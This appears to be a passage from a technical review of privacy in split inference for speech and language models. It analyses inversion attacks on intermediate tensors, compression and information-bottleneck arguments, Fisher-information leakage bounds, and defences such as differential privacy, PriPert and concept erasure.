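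How much can be recovered depends heavily on the type of feature. EnCodec comes with a decoder that turns its codes back into sound, so anyone who intercepts the codes can play the recording, including the speaker's voice. Audio rebuilt from DSA-Tokenizer's word tokens alone would probably be intelligible but retain little of the original voice.

ESRT's tensor could lie anywhere between these extremes. Du and colleagues' test produced unintelligible audio. To get better audio, an attacker could copy FIA-Flow's approach and start with a generator already trained on speech. The output would probably sound more natural, but the generator might invent details and produce a convincing voice that belongs to no real person. An attacker who had other recordings of the user could check the reconstructed voice against them.

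### Depth, pooling and unknown weights

Running more layers on the device usually makes inversion harder, but by very different amounts:

| Study | Measure | Shallower split | Deeper split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Wang (half the values set to zero) | Precision | 99.8% after 2 blocks | 77.7% after 7 blocks |
| Cunningham | Tokens recovered | 59% after 2 layers | 35% after 8 layers |
| Politis and Pappas | Tokens recovered | 97.4% after 3 layers | 94.2% after 6 layers |
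| Ren and colleagues | Objects recognised | 71.3% in the first group | 36.8% in the fourth group |

Fan and Wang set half the values to zero because their attack otherwise worked too well to show the effect of depth clearly. Their figures therefore combine the effects of depth and sparsification, and a deeper split would probably protect an unaltered tensor less than it did in their tests.

They suggest that deeper blocks both discard information and make the optimisation harder. For text, Nikolaou and colleagues' experiments suggest that the harder optimisation matters more. In GPT-2, the hidden states of different prompts generally moved further apart with depth, and SipIt took only slightly longer on the last layers than on the first. Depth therefore seems to hinder an imprecise search more than it removes information about the text. Image networks, by contrast, are trained to ignore details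 such as an object's exact position, so their deeper layers may lose those details permanently.

Pooling may be a greater obstacle. ActInv and SipIt both need a tensor with one row per token. If the device sent only an average of the rows, SipIt would have no row to check its first guess against, and ActInv would have to find the whole prompt from a single vector. The image attack in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* likewise assumes that each position in the tensor describes the corresponding part of the photo. ESRT's Q-Former removes that correspondence, but the server can still transcribe its output. Pooling therefore rules out some attacks but may not remove the information the attacker wants.

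Without the weights, an attacker can't compute gradients directly. Ren and colleagues got around this by training on pairs, and Gu and colleagues by using a similar model.

### Interpreting a failed attack

Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt and an older method, HardPrompts, on the same 20-token prompts in GPT-2. SipIt recovered every token in 28 seconds per prompt, while HardPrompts averaged 102 minutes per prompt and recovered nothing. Anyone who had tested only HardPrompts could have concluded that the hidden states were safe to share.

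Politis and Pappas propose rules to prevent this kind of mistake. For each attack *a*, they take an upper estimate *U*ₐ of the share of tokens recovered and subtract *b*ₐ, the share that an attacker would get by always guessing the commonest token. The leakage of the system is the largest difference among all the attacks tested:

*L* = maxₐ (*U*ₐ − *b*ₐ)

A defence passes if *L* is at most one percentage point over at least three runs. Since *L* is a maximum, testing another attack can raise it but never lower it. A pass applies only to the attacks and settings in the test.

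They also require evidence that the attack works when the defence is switched off, because a badly built attack would make any defence look effective. For ESRT, the equivalent would be to train the same reconstruction network on the Whisper encoder's full output, before the Q-Former condenses it. If the audio were still unintelligible, the network would be at fault, and the test would not show whether the Q-Former protects the recording.

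The type of text can affect recovery as much as the choice of attack. One simple decoder recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia articles, 65% in computer code and 100% in synthetic clinical notes, which followed fixed templates. A developer who tested only on Wikipedia would have underestimated the leakage from standardised forms.

Measured leakage also depends on whether one counts tokens or whole passages. Politis and Pappas recovered 94.2% of tokens from GPT-2's activations after the sixth layer, but only 13.7% of the 32-token passages without any mistake. That is close to the roughly 15% (0.942³²) expected if errors were independent. They then tested a defence that blends each activation with one from an earlier, unrelated text. The share of perfectly recovered passages fell below 1.5%, but the attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and 48% to 66% of the names.

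## Compression as an irreversible encoding

A failed attack can't show that a tensor is safe, so some developers argue from the encoding itself. They reason that a network that turns a large input into a small tensor has to discard information, so nobody can reverse the encoding and the tensor is safe to share. Du and colleagues made this kind of argument about ESRT's Q-Former. Whether the argument holds depends on what "irreversible" means.

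### Three meanings of "irreversible"

In the weakest sense, an encoding is irreversible if nobody can recover the exact input. Almost any lossy compression achieves this. For example, the original samples can't be recovered from an MP3 file, but a listener can still recognise the singer.

A stronger claim is that nobody can reconstruct a usable likeness of the input from the encoding, such as intelligible speech or a recognisable face. An ordinary voiceprint may meet this standard, but it still identifies the speaker.

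The strongest privacy claim is that nobody can infer a private attribute, such as the speaker's identity or language, from the tensor sent to the server. Developers have to specify which attributes the claim covers, because a tensor that revealed nothing about the input would be useless to the server.

The standards for stored biometric data that Bayerl and colleagues cite require the data to be unlinkable and renewable as well as irreversible. Suppose two banks store their customers' voiceprints after applying the same one-way transformation. Nobody can undo it, but it has to keep similar voices similar so that the banks can check callers against the records. A thief with both databases could therefore find the customers that the banks share. Neither bank could usefully replace a stolen record, because the same voice would produce nearly the same record.

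Bayerl and colleagues meet all three requirements with secret sharing, which splits each number of a voiceprint between two servers. In arithmetic that wraps around at 100, 37 could become 82 and 55, which add up to 137 and wrap around to 37. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing about the original number and cannot be matched to a record in another database. To renew the record, the servers add a random number to one share and subtract it from the other. The protection depends on the servers not pooling their shares and on fresh randomness, which ESRT's encoder does not use.

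### What fits into 30,720 numbers

Counting bits is enough to support the compression argument for exact recovery. Half a minute of raw audio takes up 7,680,000 bits, and ESRT-12B-Lite's tensor only 491,520. There are far more possible recordings than possible tensors, so many recordings must share a tensor, and an attacker can't always tell which of them the user made.

The same method shows how little space private information needs:

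| Information | Bits | Share of the tensor |
|---|---|---|
| One of 45 languages | 5.5 | 0.001% |
| Duration up to 30 seconds, in steps of 10 milliseconds | 11.6 | 0.002% |
| One person among eight billion | 33 | 0.007% |
| Transcript of 75 words (450 characters at 8 bits each) | 3,600 | 0.7% |
| Voiceprint of 512 numbers, at 16 bits each | 8,192 | 1.7% |

Everything in the table would fit into about 2.4% of the tensor. Even if noise and rounding left only one usable bit in each of the 30,720 numbers, there would be more than enough space. The tensor is therefore large enough to leak this information, but its size doesn't show that it does, because a tensor of random numbers could be just as large and reveal nothing.

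A tensor with too little capacity to single out one person among eight billion would hold fewer than 33 bits, or about four letters of text, so shrinking the tensor is not a practical way to keep it from carrying identifying information.

A few bits are sometimes enough to approximate an input image. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, averaged all the training images of each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset. For digits such as 0, 1 and 7, the average closely resembled individual images, so an attacker who learned only which digit an image showed, which takes 3.3 bits, could approximate the image fairly well. The method failed on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photos of ten kinds of object, because photos of the same kind of object, such as cats, vary too much for their average to resemble any of them.

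### What an information bottleneck removes

Du and colleagues listed the Q-Former's compression under the name "Information Bottleneck". Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced a method of that name in 1999. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the information needed for the task and *Z* the encoding. The method chooses the encoding that will

maximise *I*(*Z*; *Y*) subject to *I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *R*

where *I* is mutual information and *R* is a limit on how many bits the encoding may keep about the input.

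A tight limit removes information that doesn't help with the task, but a loose one may have no effect. Suppose the words in a recording take 3,600 bits and the voice, which is unrelated to them, takes another 8,192. If the limit *R* is 3,600 bits, the best encoding keeps only the words. If *R* is 491,520 bits, encodings with and without the voice score equally well, so the objective doesn't favor the one without the voice.

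ESRT looks much more like the loose case. Its training did not penalize keeping the voice, so only the tensor's size limited what the Q-Former could keep.

Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, point out that limiting the size of an encoding and preserving what the task needs do not prevent leakage when the input is correlated with a sensitive attribute *S*. They therefore add a separate condition:

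*I*(*S*; *Z*) = 0

This makes the encoding statistically independent of the attribute. Sending the same constant for every input satisfies the condition but is useless, and for some tasks no useful encoding can satisfy it. If *S* is the spoken language and the server has to produce a transcript from the tensor, the tensor must reveal the language. Hiding the speaker's voice is more realistic, although the choice of words may still help identify the speaker.

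The privacy funnel, a related method, aims to hide a chosen attribute rather than to compress the input. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014) describes it as the opposite optimisation to the information bottleneck, keeping *I*(*X*; *Z*) large while making *I*(*S*; *Z*) small. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) gives the example of a photo whose owner wants to hide the location or someone's emotion while preserving as much of the image as possible. The size of an encoding therefore doesn't determine whether it reveals a particular attribute.

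Finding the best encoding is hard even in theory. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) shows that both problems belong to a class with no known algorithm that is fast in every case. Designers of large networks have to settle for approximations and decide in advance which attribute to protect.

*Variational Leakage* (2021) defends general compression on the grounds that the defender may not know which attribute the attacker wants. If an attribute affects the encoding only through the input, then

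*I*(*S*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*)

so reducing the total information limits every such leak at once. But the limit helps only if it is smaller than the secret. For ESRT-12B-Lite, the tensor's size guarantees at most 491,520 bits of leakage about the speaker, when 33 would be enough to identify them.

### A lower bound on reconstruction error

Mutual information is difficult to calculate for large tensors, and it doesn't directly measure how accurate a reconstruction could be. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead uses Fisher information to derive a lower bound on reconstruction error, whatever the attack method.

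Their method requires the device to add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation *σ*, to the tensor. Let *J*(*x*) be the Jacobian, a table showing how much each number in the tensor changes when each number in the input *x* changes slightly. The Fisher information matrix is

*F*(*x*) = *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*) / *σ*²

Its entries are large when small changes in the input produce changes in the tensor that stand out from the noise. Maeng and colleagues summarise the matrix by adding up its diagonal entries and dividing by *d*, the number of values in the input:

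dFIL(*x*) = Tr *F*(*x*) / *d*

If an attacker's guesses are unbiased, meaning they average out to the true input, their mean squared error is at least 1/dFIL. For example, if the input is a single number, *x*, and the device sends 3*x* plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, then dFIL is 3²/0.6², or 25, and the minimum error is 0.04. The attacker can achieve this minimum by dividing the received number by 3.

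Real attackers can do better by using what they already know about likely inputs. If *x* usually lies close to its average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, an attacker who ignores the tensor and always guesses the average has a mean squared error of only 0.01. Maeng and colleagues therefore derived a second bound, which covers biased attackers too:

average squared error ≥ 1 / (E[dFIL(*x*)] + *P*)

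E is the average over inputs, and *P* measures how much the attacker knows in advance. If *x* is normally distributed in the example, *P* is 1/0.1², or 100, and the minimum error falls to 0.008.

For real photos, *P* must be estimated, and the bound is invalid if the estimate is too low. Maeng and colleagues had to add noise to the photos to blur the statistics slightly. The bound held against the attacks they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, but an attack on CIFAR-10 violated the bound when the standard deviation was 0.01.

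They also measured how much accuracy a system loses by adding enough noise to meet a 1/dFIL target. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy without noise was 92.7%. In the improved design, they trained the network with noise, narrowed the tensor and rewarded outputs that were strong relative to the noise.

| Split point | Target for 1/dFIL | Noise alone | Improved design |
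|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| Early | 100 | 10.1% | 58.0% |
| Middle | 10 | 22.1% | 91.4% |
| Middle | 100 | 12.9% | 84.3% |
| Late | 10 | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Late | 100 | 33.5% | 87.6% |

Narrowing the tensor was therefore useful as part of a design with measured noise, but the improvements didn't always help. On a text classifier with a late split and a target of 10, accuracy was 90.3% with noise alone and 83.0% with the improved design.

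The bound applies to the average input, so some photos may be much easier to reconstruct. It also concerns numerical error, which is a poor measure of how much meaning survives. A reconstructed recording that is slightly out of time with the original could have a large error yet be perfectly intelligible. Maeng and colleagues leave property inference to future work, so an attacker may still be able to recognise the speaker even when the bound is high.

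### Bounds for encoders without noise

The bound from 2023 falls to zero as the noise approaches zero. It therefore gives no guarantee against inversion for ESRT, which adds no noise, although inversion may still be difficult.

Hwang and colleagues improved the bound by considering separately how well each direction of change in the input survives. Suppose an input has two independent directions, with Fisher information of 100 and 1, and the attacker has no prior knowledge. The older formula averages the two and gives a minimum error of 2/(100 + 1), or about 0.02. The new one averages the errors instead:

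½ (1/100 + 1/1) = 0.505

The second direction is hard to recover however clearly the first one survives, and the older formula hides this.

They also derived a bound for encoders with no noise, which puts the compression argument in a form that one can calculate. The bound is above zero only if the encoder ignores the same directions for every input, and it is higher when those directions are hard to guess.

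Whether it would help ESRT is unclear. The spectrogram has 384,000 numbers and the Lite variant's tensor has 30,720, so for any one recording, small changes to the spectrogram in at least 353,280 directions don't affect the tensor. But the Q-Former's attention depends on the recording, so these directions may differ between recordings. If every direction affects the tensor for at least some recordings, the bound is zero again.

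In Hwang and colleagues' main tests on images, the bounds held for all the encoders but were often loose for deep, trained ones. The noise-free version also depends on how weak the response to a direction must be for that direction to count as ignored. A cutoff of 0.01% of the strongest direction's response worked, but with a cutoff of 1%, attacks could violate the bounds. Counting only directions with exactly zero response was always safe but gave very loose bounds.

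Their method can also measure error in another network's output instead of in pixels. They used LPIPS, an image-similarity measure that tracks human judgement more closely. In principle, one could use a speaker-recognition network the same way to bound how accurately an attacker could recover a voiceprint. That bound would be much closer to what ESRT's developers originally claimed, but the tests covered only images.

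### FSInfo

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, proposed a score called FSInfo, which converts Fisher information into a measure of the attacker's certainty. They define leakage as

−*H*(*X̂* | *X*)

where *X̂* is the attacker's reconstruction and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the reconstructions of a given photo vary little, the entropy is low and the leakage is high. This makes sense only for unbiased attackers. Someone who produced the same picture for every tensor would be perfectly consistent and learn nothing.

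To calculate the score, Deng and colleagues assume that the strongest attacker reaches the minimum error for unbiased attackers and that the remaining errors follow a normal distribution. This gives

FSInfo = −(1/2*d*) E[*d* ln(2π*e*) − ln det *F*(*x*)]

where det is the determinant, a single number calculated from the whole matrix. In the earlier one-number example, *F* is 25 and FSInfo is about 0.19. Doubling the noise would lower it to about −0.50. A higher score means more leakage.

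The formula requires a noise term, but most devices add no noise to what they send, so Deng and colleagues calculate *F* as if the device had added some. The score therefore depends on the assumed noise level, and systems can be compared only when that level is the same.

They also keep only the diagonal of *F*, which they present as a way to save time, but for a compressed tensor this also changes the result. When the tensor has fewer numbers than the input, the full matrix has a determinant of zero and FSInfo becomes minus infinity. The score would indicate no leakage even if the attacker could recover most of the input perfectly. Using only the diagonal usually avoids this result, but ignores how the input values jointly affect the tensor. ESRT's score would therefore depend heavily on that approximation.

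Deng and colleagues compared FSInfo with the error of a trained reconstruction network at four split points in each of two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, VGG-5 and ResNet-18. The Pearson correlation had a magnitude of 0.99 for both classifiers, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. FSInfo tracked the error more closely than dFIL, mutual information and distance correlation (a measure of statistical dependence) did.

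That is encouraging, but there are only four points per network, and reconstruction usually gets harder with depth, so any score that falls steadily with depth would do fairly well. On a third classifier, VGG-9, FSInfo and the visual similarity of the reconstructions moved in opposite directions over part of the range. Deng and colleagues suggest that their attack may have missed some of the leakage there. FSInfo could help a developer choose between split points in similar image networks, but it has not been shown to predict whether an attacker can recognise a speaker.

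The score also changed during training, starting high in untrained networks, falling as they learned and rising again with prolonged training. The tensor's shape stayed the same throughout, so leakage can vary considerably even when the amount of compression does not change.

### InstaHide and NeuraCrypt

Researchers have already broken two well-known encodings that seemed irreversible. Both were designed for sharing images to train a model, not for split inference.

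InstaHide, published in 2020, blends private images with each other and with public ones, then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) attacked the developers' public challenge, which contained 5,000 encodings of 100 private images. They first dropped the signs, which removed the effect of the random flips. They then trained a network to recognise when two encodings contained the same private image, grouped the encodings accordingly and solved for the originals. They recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. A second attack needed only one encoding of an image, but required the public images used in the blend.

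They also proved that a broad class of useful encodings can't make inputs indistinguishable. A useful encoding lets someone answer questions about the input, and enough answers distinguish it from other inputs. Suppose an encoding lets someone answer 20 independent yes-or-no questions about a photo with 80% accuracy. On average, 16 of those answers will agree with the right photo, but only 10 with an unrelated one. An attacker with two candidate photos can therefore usually tell which one produced the encoding. The proof doesn't rule out encodings that prevent an attacker from reconstructing a likeness of the input.

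*NeuraCrypt* (2021) proposed that hospitals encode X-rays with a neural network that has secret, random weights, then publish the results. The network encodes each image in patches and shuffles the patches. Its developers cautioned that surviving their own attacks didn't prove the scheme private, and they released a challenge to encourage others to attack it.

In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) solved the part of the challenge in which the attacker has both the original images and the encodings and must match them. They matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on one machine, while random guessing would match about one. They started with a network that recognised related patches with about 70% accuracy. By combining patches, they matched 2% of the images, then used those matches to improve the attack, which raised the share to 50% and then 100%. They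 could also build a working copy of the secret encoder.

NeuraCrypt's developers replied that a real attacker wouldn't have the hospital's original images, and that the more realistic part of their challenge, in which the attacker has only other X-rays, remained unsolved. Carlini and colleagues accepted that their attack needed some known originals, but a patient could get one by having a scan, and cryptographers expect encryption to withstand attackers who know some of the original messages. The attack showed that the scheme lacked the strong privacy that had motivated its design, though not that an outsider could read published encodings.

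Several features of these attacks don't apply to split inference. InstaHide blended images linearly, which let attackers solve for the originals, but a Q-Former isn't linear. The main InstaHide attack also used about 50 encodings of each image, while an ESRT device sends one tensor per recording.

The matching attack is much simpler against ESRT-4B, which has neither the secret weights nor the random shuffling that NeuraCrypt's attackers had to work around. Someone with a captured tensor and a set of candidate recordings can run each candidate through the released encoder and see which one produces the same tensor, apart from small rounding differences. An operator could use this to find out which users had submitted a particular leaked interview, without reconstructing any sound.

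## Added noise and the training away of private attributes

A device that adds fresh random noise to every tensor blocks exact matching, because the same recording no longer produces the same tensor twice. An attacker can still look for the closest match. Adding more noise gives better protection against this but makes the server's results worse. Every defence that leaves the tensor readable by the server's model faces this trade-off. Other such defences delete parts of the tensor or train the encoder to drop a chosen attribute, such as the speaker's sex.

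### Local differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a randomised output, whatever attack they use. In the local version, the user's device adds the randomness before it sends anything, so the user doesn't have to trust the server. Let *M* be the randomised procedure that turns an input into the tensor. It satisfies local differential privacy if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′ and any set *S* of possible tensors,

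Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The privacy budget *ε* limits how much more likely a tensor can be under one input than under another. The parameter *δ* is a small allowance for violating that limit, and it is zero in the following examples.

Suppose an attacker thinks a user is equally likely to have asked about asthma or HIV. After seeing the tensor, the attacker can be at most e^*ε* / (1 + e^*ε*) sure of either topic. This limit is 52.5% for *ε* = 0.1, 73% for *ε* = 1 and 99.3% for *ε* = 5, so a budget of 5 guarantees very little privacy.

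Sending repeated messages about the same input weakens the privacy guarantee. Five messages at *ε* = 1, each with fresh noise, give the same guarantee as one message at *ε* = 5. In a system like Cunningham's, where the device must upload the whole conversation again after the server deletes its cache, the server would get a second noisy copy to average with the first.

A strict guarantee also conflicts with getting a useful answer, because it covers any two inputs, however different. At *ε* = 0.1 the server could barely distinguish a question about asthma from a request for a soup recipe. Developers of text systems therefore often use a weaker form called *d*χ-privacy, in which the limit depends on the distance *d* between the inputs:

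Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] / Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *y*] ≤ e^(*η* · *d*(*x*, *x*′))

This makes words with similar embeddings hard to tell apart but leaves unrelated words distinguishable. The value of *η* is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying all of a model's embeddings by ten would make the exponent ten times as large, with no change in *η*.

### Split-and-Denoise

Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Split-and-Denoise*, applied *d*χ-privacy to split inference at the shallowest possible split, directly after the embedding table. Their method has four steps:

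1. The device looks up the embedding of each token.
2. It adds a noise vector with a random direction and an average length of *d*/*η*, where *d* here is the number of values in an embedding. It then shortens any result that is longer than the longest ordinary embedding.
3. The server runs the rest of the model on the noisy embeddings and returns one vector that represents the whole text.
4. A smaller network on the device corrects this vector, using the noisy embeddings and the exact noise that the device added.

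The device has to make the correction because only it has the noise values. A server that could remove the noise by itself could probably recover the text too. The operator trains the correcting network in advance on public text with artificial noise, to bring its output as close as possible to the vector that clean embeddings would have produced.

With the correction, BERT-base at *η* = 100 reached an AUC of 0.675 on a test of whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, compared with 0.535 for noisy embeddings without correction. Mai and colleagues report average accuracy losses of 4.3% to 5.3% across three families of models, relative to using no noise.

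Those small losses make the remaining utility look better than it was. On another paraphrase detection test, the small version of GPT-2 was 72.0% accurate without noise and 69.1% accurate at *η* = 100. But its AUC at *η* = 100 was only 0.579, where 0.5 is chance, so much of that accuracy may have come from mostly giving the more common answer.

The privacy evidence comes mainly from one attack, which replaced each noisy embedding with the nearest token in the vocabulary. At *η* = 100 it recovered fewer than 1% of the tokens from BERT models. The formal guarantee at that setting is very weak, because if two words have embeddings a distance of 1 apart, a given noisy embedding may be up to e^100 times as likely under one as under the other.

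An attacker who only has to choose between two words also has an easier task than one who searches the whole vocabulary. With 768 values per embedding, *η* = 100 and the same invented distance of 1, this attacker would be wrong about 4% of the time, ignoring the shortening step. A server that cannot read a prompt could therefore still check whether it mentions one drug or another.

The method works for classifying or comparing texts, where the server returns a single vector. Text generation is harder because an error in one token affects all later tokens, and Mai and colleagues leave it to future work. They also found that accuracy on larger models, such as OPT-6.7B, still needed improvement.

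### Measuring how layers amplify errors

Fan and Wang's tests showed that plain noise can ruin a language model's answers before it is strong enough to hide the prompt. They looked for a more effective way to apply the same amount of disturbance, starting from how errors propagate backwards through a layer.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 0.1. An attacker whose estimate of the output is off by 0.01 will be off by 0.1 in the input, ten times as much. If the layer multiplies by 10 instead, the same error shrinks to 0.001. A defender would like layers of the first type, where a small disturbance to the output misleads the attacker badly. To measure this property, Fan and Wang define the Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF) as

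PAF = E Σᵢ | ‖*J*‖ cos *θ*ᵢ / √(*σ*ᵢ + 1) |

*J* is the layer's Jacobian. The eigenvalues *σ*ᵢ of *JJ*ᵀ measure how strongly the layer responds in different directions, *θ*ᵢ measures how closely a random error lines up with each direction, and E is the average over random errors. A high PAF is supposed to mean that the layer resists inversion.

PAF ranged from 0.116 to 5.281 across the layers of Falcon3-1B that the device runs. Activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps inside each block, had low PAF in all four models tested, and Fan and Wang call them weak links. Removing them made the model produce only meaningless characters.

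The formula gives about 0.1 for the layer that multiplies by 0.1 and about 1 for the layer that multiplies by 10. The true amplification factors are 10 and 0.1 respectively, so PAF ranks the two layers in the wrong order, which is a good reason to doubt the score.

In the experiment meant to confirm PAF, Fan and Wang predicted that bypassing a high-PAF layer would make their attack, ActInv, more successful. That would produce a positive correlation between a bypassed layer's PAF and reconstruction quality. The correlations they report are negative, from −0.59 to −0.81, yet they treat them as confirmation. PAF therefore isn't a dependable guide to where a developer should split a model.

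### PriPert

The defence that Fan and Wang built, PriPert, doesn't use the PAF formula itself, so one can judge it by its results. Let *δ* be the change that the device makes to the tensor and Δ the resulting error in the attacker's reconstructed embeddings. PriPert looks for the change that will

maximise ‖Δ‖ subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *μ*

where *μ* limits the size of the change. In the version that worked best, the device estimates how sensitive the reconstruction is to each number in the tensor, ranks the numbers accordingly and sets a chosen share of them to zero. Ordinary sparsification simply removes the smallest numbers.

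The table shows ActInv's precision on the general questions in AlpacaEval, along with GPT-4o's average grade for the model's answers, from 0 to 4.

| Share set to zero by PriPert | Qwen3-0.6B: precision | Qwen3-0.6B: grade | Falcon3-1B: precision | Falcon3-1B: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.6% | 3.22 | 94.5% | 2.38 |
| 30% | 59.9% | 3.11 | 82.9% | 2.28 |
| 50% | 37.3% | 2.92 | 58.5% | 1.19 |
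| 70% | 18.0% | 2.63 | 32.6% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 3.5% | 2.34 | 7.1% | 0.48 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, PriPert protected privacy much better than plain noise at about the same utility. With 70% of the values set to zero, the answers were graded 2.63 and ActInv's precision was 18%, compared with 2.64 and 94.5% for noise of variance 0.1. The results were much worse on Falcon3-1B, whose answers were already poor when more than half of the reconstructed tokens were still correct.

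The average grade understates the damage to accuracy and completeness. With half the values at zero, Qwen3-0.6B scored 3.82 for style and 3.51 for clarity, but 2.33 for accuracy and 1.48 for completeness.

PriPert took 4.37 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a high-end desktop graphics card, compared with about one second for plain noise or sparsification. Fan and Wang report that processing only the most meaningful tokens, such as names, could reduce PriPert's time to about 1.16 seconds. All of these methods would take longer on a phone.

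PriPert also weakened three earlier attacks. On Qwen3-8B with half the values set to zero, the average of PIA's precision and recall was 46.1% with PriPert and 95.6% with ordinary sparsification. But none of these attacks was designed for PriPert. Fan and Wang are only partly right to argue that ActInv already counts as an adaptive attack because its cosine distance ignores zeros.

Suppose part of the true tensor is (3, 4) and PriPert sends (3, 0). The correct prompt produces (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the values sent, while a wrong prompt that produces (3, 0) has a similarity of 1. The zeros therefore lead ActInv away from the correct prompt. An attacker who compared only the nonzero positions would find that the correct prompt matches exactly.

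Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 values per token, so after PriPert removes half of them, the server still receives 512 unaltered values for each token. SipIt, which tries tokens one at a time, could check its guesses against those values alone. Fan and Wang don't report testing such an attack, so their figures may greatly overstate the protection against a server whose operator knows about PriPert.

### InfoDecom

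Noise is wasteful if much of it hides details that the server doesn't need. *InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2026) removes some of those details from images before adding noise. It is designed for devices that run only the first few layers of an image classifier, where the tensor still contains most of the picture.

The device first divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block with 64 frequency coefficients, as JPEG compression does. These range from the block's average brightness to its finest texture. InfoDecom deletes the strongest coefficients, which mostly describe the broad shapes people use to recognise a picture, and keeps 54 in the main setting.

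Next, the developer trains the model with an added penalty:

*L* = *L*(task) + *λ* · average of ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖²

where *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the tensors of two randomly chosen images. The penalty pulls the tensors closer together, so that it becomes harder to tell which image produced which tensor. Finally, the device adds enough Gaussian noise to meet a target for FSInfo, the leakage score that the same team had proposed earlier.

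Deng and colleagues left out each step in turn and trained a network to reconstruct the images. The results below are for ResNet-18 on the small photos in CIFAR-10.

| Version | Server's accuracy | Mean squared error of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| No removal of coefficients | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| No training penalty | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| No noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

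Removing coefficients before adding noise raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points at the same FSInfo target, because the device then needed less noise. The formal guarantee depends on the noise, but leaving it out lowered the attack's reconstruction error by only 2%.

A larger error also doesn't necessarily mean that the photo's content is hidden. The remaining edges and textures are enough for the server to classify the picture, so an attacker could classify it too. Deng and colleagues define private information as what a person could recognise in the picture, and don't test whether the tensor reveals particular attributes. When more coefficients were deleted, leaving 41, the error rose to 0.150 and accuracy fell to 69.1%. With 32 left, accuracy fell to 36.5%.

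Applying the same idea to speech would be difficult, because the resonances that identify a speaker also distinguish vowels.

### Training against an adversary

A developer who wants to hide one particular attribute can train the encoder against a classifier that tries to detect it:

1. Keep the encoder fixed and train the classifier to predict the attribute from the tensors.
2. Keep the classifier fixed and adjust the encoder so that the server's task still works but the classifier does worse.
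3. Repeat both steps until neither side improves much, then discard the classifier.

A gradient reversal layer combines the first two steps. It reverses the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so each update improves the classifier while making the encoder's output harder for the classifier to use.

Making the classifier give wrong answers isn't always enough. If it always mistakes men for women and women for men, an attacker can reverse its answers. Some developers therefore train the encoder to make the classifier as uncertain as possible.

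The encoder only has to defeat the classifier it trains against, so it can move the private information into a form that this classifier misses but another would detect. In the 2019 speech test by Srivastava and colleagues, adversarial training nearly stopped a classifier from identifying known speakers but made unfamiliar voices slightly easier to match.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure calculates which directions in the tensor reveal the attribute and removes them, without training against a classifier. The best-known method is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), introduced in 2023.

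Suppose each tensor has only two numbers, which vary independently and by similar amounts. Tensors from group A average (3, 1) and those from group B average (1, 1). The averages differ only in the first number, so LEACE removes it. The averages are now equal, and a linear classifier trained on this data can do no better than a constant guess.

Real tensors need more care because their numbers vary by different amounts and tend to change together. The developer collects labelled tensors and calculates the average of each group and the covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how the numbers vary together. LEACE rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, removes the directions in which the group averages differ and then undoes the rescaling. One matrix does all of this:

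*P* = *I* − *Σ*^(1/2) *UU*ᵀ *Σ*^(−1/2)

where *I* is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and *U* contains the directions to remove. The device multiplies each tensor by *P*, which takes little time.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If one number is −2 half the time and 2 half the time in group A, and always 0 in group B, its average is 0 in both groups. LEACE then removes nothing, but an attacker can separate the groups perfectly by squaring the number.

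### Erasure during training

A developer can apply LEACE once, after training the encoder, but the directions it removes may also carry information that the server needs. If training continues afterwards, the encoder can learn to encode the private attribute in other directions. Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, address both problems by recalculating *P* every five passes through the data while the encoder is training. Their system also uses adversarial training and an information bottleneck.

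The method is designed for features sent over a noisy radio link. The encoder compresses an image or sound into 128 numbers, and the receiver uses them for a task. In the main test, the receiver had to tell whether a person in a photo was smiling, and an attacker tried to infer the person's sex.

As a reference point, Eid and colleagues calculated how well an attacker could do with the correct answer to the task but without the tensor. This "label-only floor" was 58.0% for these photos because one sex was more common than the other.

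| Defence | Smile detection | Attacker's accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 56.9% |
| Adversarial training with gradient reversal | 84.0% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial training for uncertainty | 85.2% | 57.0% |
| Erasure after training | 60.7% | 56.0% |
| Erasure during training | 86.2% | 54.8% |

The clearest result is that erasing the attribute after training almost destroyed the receiver's ability to detect smiles, while erasing it during training did not. The table also shows that the version with gradient reversal leaked much more than the encoder with no defence, which is another reason to be careful with adversarial training.

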